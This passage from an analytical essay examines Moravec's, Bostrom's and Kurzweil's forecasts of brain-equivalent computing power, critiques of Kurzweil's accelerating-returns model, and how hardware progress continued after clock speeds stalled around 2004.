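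The later date fits Moravec's argument better, because he held that AI advances with the machines ordinary researchers can afford. In 2004 he recalled the forecast as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, which has the right years but a different price. If 2010 was a forecast of hardware alone, it was slightly pessimistic. By Moravec's account, several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million.

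### Bostrom's range

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) calculated an upper estimate of the brain's processing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He doubted that the true value could be much higher, but thought it could be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together and carry the same message. A finer time resolution in the simulation might raise the estimate tenfold, but this would delay the hardware by only three to five years.

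Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower figure. He saw no reason to think the retina wastes more of its activity than the cortex does. If anything, he expected evolution to have optimised a basic task such as edge detection more thoroughly than abstract thought.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. The table applies the formula from the first section to both forecasters' figures. The last column uses a two-year doubling time, which neither of them used for his dates.

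| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ for $1,000, from a 1999 personal computer | 20 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| Bostrom, low: 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | 6 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| Bostrom, high: 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in a supercomputer | 17 | 2015 | 2024 | 2032 |

Bostrom's published dates were 2004 to 2008 for the low figure and 2015 to 2024 for the high one. The later range follows from the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, while the rounded 10¹⁷ would give about 2014 to 2022. He allowed up to ten more years before AI laboratories could use machines of this size.

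Bostrom himself noticed a problem with the early dates. A computer with 10¹⁴ operations per second is sufficient only if programmers can replace each group of a thousand neurons with something that needs much less computation. If they must first build a whole brain to work out these replacements, they will already have human-level AI by the time they find them, and the first such machine would need a speed closer to the upper figure.

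In an August 2000 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene would get its power from many processors working in parallel, without a dramatic increase in the speed of each one. He therefore wanted to interpret Moore's law as a statement about price-performance, which he thought might diverge from chip speed. The two did diverge four years later, when clock speeds stalled.

By October 2005, Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and passed Moravec's estimate, but Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 neurons in much greater biological detail. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a hundred times his upper estimate, so even that estimate holds only for a fairly crude model of the neuron.

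### How each forecast gets past silicon

Moravec's main argument against predicted limits on silicon chips was that engineers had wrongly predicted such limits before. In the mid-1970s, chips had about ten thousand components and details approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Experts were already warning of uneven impurities, interference between wires and overheating. Progress then sped up as manufacturers changed to shorter wavelengths, placed impurities more precisely and lowered voltages, often using methods that had existed in laboratories for years. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, with factories costing nearly a billion dollars and details nearing 0.1 micrometres, he expected the same outcome.

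The experience of the 1970s shows that a long list of obstacles is weak evidence that progress will stop, but not that every remedy can be repeated. Lowering the voltage, one of the remedies on Moravec's list, stopped working within a few years of his paper.

For the longer term, Moravec looked to single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which exploit the wave behaviour of electrons. In 1998 these devices worked mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. He expected that shrinking them to about 10 nanometres would let them work at room temperature, with more than a thousand times the density of existing circuits and possibly a thousand times the speed. He also mentioned quantum computers, and single-molecule switches that might fit a billion times more circuitry into a given volume.

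Moravec wrote that humanlike robots would probably arrive without help from molecular or quantum computers, so his forecast did not depend on Drexler's molecular machines. It did depend on a successor to the conventional transistor. He thought existing methods would last another decade and lead to chips with over 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of his brain estimate, which left ten more doublings. He expected quantum-interference components to enter the chips towards the end of that decade and then take over.

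Bostrom expected "present silicon technology" to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He was somewhat reassured that computing had already moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits without leaving the trend. Most of his remedies extended chip-making, such as printing with extreme ultraviolet light or X-rays, stacking circuits in layers, making larger wafers and replacing silicon with gallium arsenide. He also listed quantum transistors and using many moderately fast processors together. The original paper mentions molecular nanotechnology only in a note, as something to consider in the longer term. In the 2005 postscript he mentioned it again as a way to map a brain in enough detail to copy it, the second use that Drexler had proposed.

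Bostrom was more cautious than Moravec about the trend. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. After that, forecasters would have to ask what is physically feasible, but they could not work out from that when anything would happen. Bostrom's upper dates, 2015 and 2024, fall after this cutoff, yet he calculated them by continuing the same exponential. By his own standard, they deserve less confidence than the dates for the lower figure.

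### Software and the thirty years at 1 MIPS

Forecasts of machine intelligence had failed before. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found that several parts of the field had achieved early, dramatic success and then run into sudden difficulty. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1960 a program by Simon and two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice. Machine translation had also begun well, but the problems researchers solved first turned out to be the easy ones.

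Dreyfus objected to treating early successes as the first steps on a continuous path to intelligence. He argued that people rely on abilities, such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the accidental, that no one could program on a digital computer. If he was right, progress on tasks that need these abilities would require a completely different kind of machine, and faster digital computers would not help.

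Moravec's 1998 paper explains the same disappointments differently from Dreyfus, whom it does not mention. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed shrinking budgets. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. As computing became cheaper, researchers bought cheaper machines and more of them. After 1990 the power available to a single program grew, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

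Chess is the strongest evidence for this explanation. Programs went from very poor play to world-champion level in forty years, through a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions they could search. Simon's forecast came true thirty years late, on digital hardware. This undermines Dreyfus's use of chess as an example, but success in chess doesn't show whether the same approach would work for translation or everyday reasoning.

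The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in the peer commentary. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew. Hanson saw no reason for progress on those problems to keep pace with hardware. He also asked why, if progress depended on computing power per researcher, the field should not dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

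Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers whose machines start at 100 MIPS and double in power every year would have brain-scale computers in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He therefore accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if computing power suddenly became abundant, and claimed only that computing power was the limiting factor under current conditions. This claim is much weaker than saying that intelligence follows once the hardware is fast enough. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that machines with 10¹⁴ instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after his date for the hardware.

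Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. Researchers would need to find the brain's learning rules and initial structure, then give an artificial network cameras, microphones and perhaps robot limbs to learn from. He thought the initial structure might be fairly simple, because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. He estimated that enough would be known by about 2012, but called this "a wild guess". He also thought backpropagation, the method used to train today's large neural networks, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

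The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had relied on the same hardware trend five years earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

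Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, and that computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Closing that gap would take about 50 years if computing power doubled every 18 months. Vinge thought it might never close, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips and the hardware trend would level off.

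In his dialogue, Yudkowsky objects more generally to all these dates. The computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much its builders know about intelligence, and nobody could plot that knowledge or say how much hardware a given amount of it would save. A reliable hardware curve therefore gives only one of the three quantities a forecast needs. Bostrom's last postscript, from March 2008, is consistent with this. He explained that he had presented a case for superintelligence by 2033 but had not meant to deny that there was a case against it, and he put the probability below 50%.

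## Kurzweil's claim that nanotubes would take over from silicon, 1999 to 2011

Moravec and Bostrom listed devices that might keep the trend going after silicon. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, went further. He claimed that, by a general law, a successor always arrives and growth speeds up over time. He made the case in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and gave the equations in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001).

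### Five paradigms and a sixth

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He sorted them into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. A new paradigm takes over as the old one levels off, so computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially even though no single paradigm can sustain that growth.

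Kurzweil's points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil gives an economic explanation for why each new technology arrives in time to replace the last. In *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge, he wrote that the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the current one become apparent. By his account, transistors arrived when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum.

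Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. The sixth paradigm would then be computing in three dimensions. He mentioned stacked silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing, but he favoured the carbon nanotube, a cylinder of carbon about one nanometre across that can serve as the channel of a transistor. He estimated that a cubic inch of circuits built from nanotubes would have a million times the computing power of a person's brain.

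By his own figure for the brain, that is 2 × 10²² calculations per second. He gave no figure for the heat. If nanotube circuits matched the 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt that Freitas calculated for Drexler's rod logic, the cubic inch would give off two megawatts of heat. A solid block also lacks the large cooling surface of a flat chip.

The sixth paradigm also combines two changes, from flat chips to layered ones and from silicon to nanotubes. Manufacturers can stack silicon in layers without nanotubes, and they could make flat chips out of nanotubes, so evidence for one change is weak evidence for the other.

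Kurzweil grew more confident in the following years. In April 2002, eWeek's *Internet Insight* (2002) quoted him on "major strides" in three-dimensional nanotube circuits. A month later, in *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, Finney (2002) forwarded to a mailing list an *EE Times* article whose headline described CMOS as dying "with successor nowhere in sight". About four years after the 1999 book, Kurzweil said everyone now believed that three-dimensional molecular computing was feasible and would arrive in plenty of time. Kurzweil (2007) called this a mainstream view among Intel's engineers and said that a nanotube-based circuit would reach the market the next year. Laboratories have since built working nanotube chips, but in 2026 commercial processors still use silicon transistors.

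### The $1,000 brain

Kurzweil's brain-compute estimate multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's and about a twelfth of Bostrom's upper one. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. By about 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of ten billion brains.

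From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil based his dates on the simple operations of a neural network, which he thought specialised hardware could perform at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor performs its instructions. He estimated that this saving made his dates about six years earlier. Without it, his other assumptions give a date of about 2029.

He also expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010, which was a few years too early. China's Tianhe-1A led the November 2010 TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, with 2.6 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. The first machine to exceed 2 × 10¹⁶, his estimate for the brain, was Tianhe-2 in June 2013.

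In 2005 Kurzweil lowered his estimate to 10¹⁶. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, still keeps the date of 2023. This is consistent, because halving the target saves only one doubling, which by then takes less than a year on his curve. The same appendix puts the computation needed to simulate the important details of every neuron and connection at 10¹⁹. On the same curve, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2032.

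### The growth model

Kurzweil's equations are meant to explain why the growth should accelerate. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers help people add to the knowledge:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and V grows at the same rate. This is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

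To get acceleration, Kurzweil added N, the money spent on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. New knowledge now depends on how good the computers are and on how many of them people buy:

N = N₀e^(gt)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The 2001 essay gives a solution of the form (a^(bt))^(ct), multiplied by a constant, and calls it a double exponential. But exponents multiply, so (a^(bt))^(ct) = a^(bct²), which is an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas a double exponential's rises by the same percentage.

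The assumptions do lead to a double exponential if one solves them correctly. Substituting V = c₁W and dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge:

(1/W) dW/dt = c₁c₂N₀e^(gt)

Integrating both sides from time zero gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

which has an exponential inside an exponential. The 2005 appendix solves the equations this way, up to the constant, so the slip in the essay did no damage to his conclusion. It also offers a second route. If knowledge grows at the rate W + W ln W, where the logarithm stands for the benefit of being part of a larger network, the result is again a double exponential.

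Neither curve ever reaches infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book whose chapter on Kurzweil is sceptical, explains that the word "singularity" comes from the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Kurzweil's appendix includes an equation that would do this, dW/dt = W^a, in which knowledge (W) becomes infinite at a finite date if a is greater than 1. He rejected it because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. His Singularity is therefore a period of very fast change, and nothing in the mathematics marks when it begins.

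A blog series from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argues that whether exponential growth feels explosive depends on its rate. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a wealth explosion. The series puts the growth of computing power over several decades at about 60% a year, or a doubling roughly every 18 months.

### What the fitted curve implies

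Kurzweil did not calculate his dates from measured values of c₁, c₂ and N. He fitted a double exponential to the plotted machines:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the power of 3.4 is 1, and the formula gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or one every 28 hours. For 2000, it gives 10^(20.4 − 11) = 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion per second. The slope of the exponent gives the doubling time in any year.

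| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 0.35 |

The acceleration has little effect on the date of the $1,000 brain. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ from the curve's value for 2000 takes 22.9 doublings. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years, this would have happened in about 2028 instead of late 2023. The effect is larger for the ten billion brains, which would have come in 2068 instead of 2049.

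A slower doubling time delays the forecast much more. From the same starting point, the $1,000 brain arrives in 2046 at two years per doubling and in 2069 at three. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* reviewed the many versions of the law and the evidence for them. The economist Arnold Kling, summarising that work, wrote that whichever version one picks, the data tend to show a doubling time longer than the popular eighteen months, perhaps closer to three years. He singled out Kurzweil's forecasts as the kind for which this matters.

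The last row of the table shows that the formula cannot hold for the whole century, at least for computers that erase information. If each calculation in 2100 erased a single bit at the Landauer limit, the computing bought for $1,000 would give off nearly 7 × 10³⁷ watts, more than a hundred billion times the output of the Sun. Kurzweil wrote that, according to his models, computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century. His own curve contradicts this if it is extended to 2100, though the dates he listed stop at 2059.

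The curve also fits badly with the model meant to explain it. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to N, the spending on computation. In the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 1.2% a year, so spending should have risen at the same rate. The 2005 appendix gives annual spending as about a trillion dollars, which would imply some $280 billion in 1900, in the same dollars. The machines for sale then were mechanical calculators and punched-card tabulators, so actual spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year. Either extra spending adds much less to progress than the model assumes, or something else holds progress back.

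*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares the growth in transistor density with the research effort behind it, estimated by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, while the doubling time stayed near two years. If growth were proportional to effort, an 18-fold increase would have cut the doubling time to about six weeks.

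They measure research effort, while Kurzweil measures spending on computers, and transistor density is only one component of price-performance. These differences are still far too small to explain the mismatch. Moore's law held steady because companies spent more on each doubling, and such a trend can end when budgets stop growing, even if physics allows further doublings.

### Does a faster successor always arrive?

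The succession argument can be made without the equations. A pattern that has held through five kinds of machine might hold for a sixth, even if nobody can explain the acceleration.

The longer record partly supports it. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since clerks calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. The growth began long before integrated circuits, but Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

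That break matters for the forecast. Kurzweil drew a curve that bends upwards smoothly through the whole century. Over the past, this curve is hard to tell apart from two straight lines on the same logarithmic scale, a shallow one before the war and a steep one after it. But they lead to very different forecasts, because the two lines give no reason to expect growth to speed up again.

The best statistical evidence for Kurzweil's view comes from Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They tested six long series on information storage, transmission and processing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject growth at a single exponential rate but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. But a series whose growth rate changed only once would also fail the first test, and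 they questioned whether such trends could last.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well extending past trends would have forecast the progress of 62 technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates, then compared them with what followed. A rule that ties cost to cumulative production was the most accurate, and a plain exponential in time was nearly as accurate. These results support trend extrapolation in general.

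Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated each technology as moving at a steady average rate with random surprises every year. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has an error whose variance grows as

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from uncertainty about the average rate. The typical error of a forecast 23 years ahead is 5.3 times the typical surprise of a single year if the forecast is based on a century of data, and 8.7 times if it is based on a decade.

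Kurzweil was therefore right to use a long series if the average growth rate is constant, but his central claim is that it changes. If it does, older data are less informative about the present rate, and he has to rely on the last few decades, which would make his errors larger. These studies support a steady exponential with a widening margin of error. They do not test whether growth will accelerate, or whether a particular new material will provide it.

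Kurzweil's choice of machines could also distort the curve. He picked famous ones, which may be famous because they were unusually good for their time. Early computers were often built singly for governments, so their prices depend partly on how costs were counted. Kurzweil could defend his selection by saying that a forecast of the most advanced machines should use data on such machines. In 2007, he also presented a chart of Moravec's data, which covered different computers and, he said, showed the same progression. His selection is therefore unlikely to have created the overall rise, though two collections of notable machines may share the same bias.

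Selection is a more serious problem for the paradigms, because a chart of computers that people used includes only the new technologies that succeeded. IBM spent years on computers with superconducting switches called Josephson junctions and ended the programme in 1983. Seymour Cray built his Cray-3 supercomputer from gallium arsenide, one of the materials on Bostrom's list, and his company went bankrupt in 1995. Both technologies offered faster switches than the silicon of their day, but they lost because silicon kept improving while engineers struggled to make them work. A forecaster who counts only the technologies that took over sees four successes in four attempts, and four is a small number from which to infer a law.

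The explanation by pressure also poorly fits the most important handover, from vacuum tubes to transistors. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, a year after the public first saw ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer. The laboratory belonged to a telephone company that wanted better amplifiers and switches. Designers kept building better tube computers for another decade. The transistor was available early because Bell Labs had developed it for telephone equipment, before tube computers approached their limits. If successors usually appear this way, the end of silicon does not by itself make one more likely to be ready.

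In transport, the succession of faster technologies stopped. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the novelist Charles Stross, who observed that people around 1950 pictured the future in terms of faster travel. This was reasonable, because trains had overtaken horses, aeroplanes had overtaken trains, and jets were overtaking propellers. Yet an ordinary airliner today flies no faster than one from the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers at supersonic speed until 2003, but it cost too much to run. Kurzweil's critics need only show that a better technology could exist without ever becoming cheap enough to replace the old one.

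IBM's Randy Isaac saw Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil considered this view but preferred to see the law as one case of an evolutionary process. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions made with the law become production targets, which then seem to confirm it, although he finds the law's performance less impressive than its reputation. If shared targets explain part of the regularity, that part depends on an industry with common suppliers, factories and plans. Makers of nanotube chips would have to rebuild most of this while competing with companies that already have it.

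Growth in computing may continue after Moore's law ends. Denning (2017) distinguishes chip-level growth from growth in the whole computer system, where parallel processors, memory, networks, compilers and cooling all contribute. Kurzweil had likewise insisted that the right measure was price-performance, which depends on many layers of invention. His argument on this point was stronger than that of critics who equated the end of shrinking transistors with the end of cheaper computing. But it weakens his case for nanotubes, since computing can keep getting cheaper for a while without a sixth paradigm.

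### Brain scanning and Allen's complexity brake

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware capacity a "necessary but not sufficient condition" and says that the machine's organisation and content, the software of intelligence, matter just as much. Critics sometimes wrongly present him as believing that fast enough hardware will think.

Kurzweil preferred to get the software by copying the brain's design. Researchers could cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection. He cited a plan at Carnegie Mellon to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, which he thought was close to what the task needed. He also expected improvements in scanners that work from outside the skull. Nanobots the size of blood cells, viable by 2030, would record the finest details from inside the brain. Kurzweil thus gave nanotechnology both of the roles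 that Drexler had given it. In the essay he also mentioned training large neural networks, and predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century.

*Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will do everything a human can in 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He kept the 2029 date in his 2024 book. Because that date falls before nanobots were due, reaching it would require scanning brains by other means or training AI without scanning.

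In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this part of the forecast in *Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain scientifically in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that none of these was likely by 2045.

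They gave most weight to the first. In a passage reproduced by the blog alfin2200 (2011), they wrote that running today's software faster would not be enough, and that smarter software required an understanding of human cognition that science had only begun to develop. They did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially, because of what they called the "complexity brake". According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they held that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, which makes the brain harder to understand as they learn more.

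The complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described resembles what Bloom and colleagues later measured in semiconductors, where each further step took more effort but growing budgets offset the difficulty for decades. Predicting how fast brain science will advance therefore also requires knowing how quickly its resources and instruments improve, and Allen and Greaves had no such figures.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. He repeated that the hardware trend continues after any one paradigm ends. For software, he cited a planning problem that could be solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. This shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but a program that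 could solve the planning problem slowly already existed in 1988. Allen and Greaves were discussing a problem that no existing program could solve, even slowly.

Kurzweil responded to the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be simpler than the finished brain looks, a position he had defended the year before against the biologist PZ Myers. According to an account of that dispute by The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society, the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because much of it repeats. That is far too little to specify the brain's connections one by one, so most of the structure must come from repeating a limited number of patterns and from learning. Both men agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone.

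Taking the cell that reads the genome as given, the argument limits how much information the initial design contains, but not how long people need to understand it. The genome acts through folding proteins and interacting cells, and a short set of instructions can produce results that are very hard to trace back to it. Kurzweil's figure therefore counters the claim that every neural circuit needs its own explanation, but it does not show how fast neuroscience will progress.

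The brake also applies much less to the third route on Allen's list, training a network on examples, because people can find a working method by trial and error without knowing how the brain learns. Allen and Greaves doubted that this approach would reach human level without guidance from brain science. Kurzweil had named it in 2001 as one of the "compelling scenarios", but called copying the brain the most compelling.

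## How computing power kept growing after chips hit their power limit, 2004 to 2026

Kurzweil expected silicon to last until about 2019, but heat stopped clock speeds from rising around 2004. No successor technology was ready, yet the computing power people could buy kept growing on silicon for two more decades.

### Clock speeds stall and cores multiply

*Dennard scaling*, a set of notes on supercomputing, dates the first signs that Dennard's rule was failing to 2004, with Intel's Prescott version of the Pentium 4, and the real breakdown to around 2006. Engineers then used the transistors they could still add to build more cores, each a complete processor. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark silicon and the end of multicore scaling*, date the move to multiple cores to 2005 and describe it as partly a response to the failure of Dennard scaling. If 90% of a program divides perfectly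 among the cores and the rest must run in sequence, two cores run it 1.8 times as fast as one core, and 16 cores run it 6.4 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of cores gives less than a tenfold gain, because the undivided tenth takes as long as before.

Power also limits how many cores can run at once. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modelled this limit for a range of parallel programs and estimated that more than half of a chip would have to stay switched off, or "dark", by the 8-nanometre generation. They also estimated that the programs would typically run only about eight times as fast by 2024.

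That was a reasonable forecast for general-purpose processors running ordinary software. Neural networks turned out to be an unusually favourable case because nearly all of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Almost all of this multiplication can be split among thousands of small processors, and designers can build hardware that does nothing else.

### The shared roadmap ends

Since the 1990s the chip industry had coordinated its plans through a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which forecasters of machine intelligence also used. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, plots historical data for 1976 to 1999 and the roadmap's 2002 projections for 2001 to 2016. More than a third of the charted period was therefore a forecast, which engineers had made about two years before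 clock speeds stalled.

The last ITRS came out in 2016. HPCwire reported that it expected shrinking transistors to become uneconomic in 2021, but said Moore's law would continue for some time and criticised the press for announcing the law's end every five to ten years. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016), published in *Nature* that February, expected the industry to abandon its pursuit of the law soon. MIT Technology Review wrote that the law was "grinding to a halt" and noted that Intel had delayed its 10-nanometre chips from 2016 to 2017. It also expected chips to become more specialised, for graphics among other tasks, which has been its most accurate prediction.

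The roadmap's organisers had already begun to treat shrinking transistors as one topic among several. Semiconductor Digest reports that seven teams replaced the roadmap's 17 working groups in 2015, and only one, "More Moore", was named for continuing Moore's law. In May 2016 the engineering society IEEE announced a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which would cover whole computer systems, including software.

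The end of the ITRS is a partial test of the idea that Moore's law was self-fulfilling because companies shared a target. Transistors kept shrinking after 2016, so the shared roadmap was not essential. But the few companies still making the most advanced chips kept buying from the same equipment makers, which preserved much of the coordination.

### What a transistor costs

Moore's original law concerned the cheapest way to make a component, and by that measure it has probably ended. The evidence comes mostly from analysts and the trade press, because manufacturers do not publish their prices for wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips.

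Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 in the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. For A16, a process two generations beyond 3 nanometres in TSMC's naming, he estimates about $11, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the specific figures. The estimates come from a proprietary model whose details he sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check them.

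Bajarin gives several reasons for the rise. A factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the 5-nanometre generation and will cost $28 to 30 billion for 2 nanometres and A16. Manufacturers used to carry over 60 to 70% of their equipment from one generation to the next. Much of the old equipment is now useless because the newest transistors wrap the gate entirely around the channel and the newest chips receive their power from the back. Defects also ruin a larger share of large chips.

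Trade reports put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for 3 nanometres. TSMC advertised roughly 15% more transistors in the same area. If all three numbers are right, each transistor costs about 30% more (1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30), before accounting for any difference in defects.

In *Moore's Law broken?*, the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson recalls that Moore proposed a test in the 1990s, under which the law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. If density doubles, a 30% rise still cuts the cost per transistor by about a third. The reported step to 2 nanometres meets neither condition, since the area costs 50% more and density is nowhere near doubling.

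Hutcheson's own example is weaker. He supposes that density grows by 7% over two years while inflation adds 8.2% to costs, and concludes that the cost per transistor must rise. It rises by about 1% in current dollars but falls by more than 6% when adjusted for the same inflation. His conclusion therefore depends on the further costs of more complex manufacturing, which he mentions but does not quantify in the example.

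The ITRS was roughly right that shrinking transistors would reach an economic limit around 2021. Bajarin says the cost per transistor stopped falling some years before its current rise. Manufacturers have kept shrinking transistors anyway because, in his account, AI companies will pay for denser and more efficient chips even if they are no cheaper per transistor.

### What replaced faster transistors

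The chips behind this demand are accelerators, which specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are descendants of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip for drawing images. Graphics and neural networks both require the same calculation on many pieces of data at once, so a GPU issues each instruction to a whole group of small arithmetic units. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy fetching, decoding and scheduling instructions. A GPU does this work once for the whole group, which reduces the energy used per calculation.

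In 2017 the American chip designer NVIDIA added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs. One of NVIDIA's ordinary arithmetic units does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4 × 4 tables of numbers as matrices and added a third table, all in one cycle. Each of the 16 results needs four multiplications and four additions, so a single instruction performs 64 of each. Later versions handled larger tables.

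Designers also used shorter numbers. A neural network can work despite rounding errors that would ruin a weather simulation, so it can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number where scientific software normally uses 64. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need less wiring. Multiplying them also takes much less circuitry, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

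NVIDIA's presentation *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) splits the company's progress by cause. NVIDIA's fastest chip did 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 and 4,000 trillion in 2023, a thousandfold gain.

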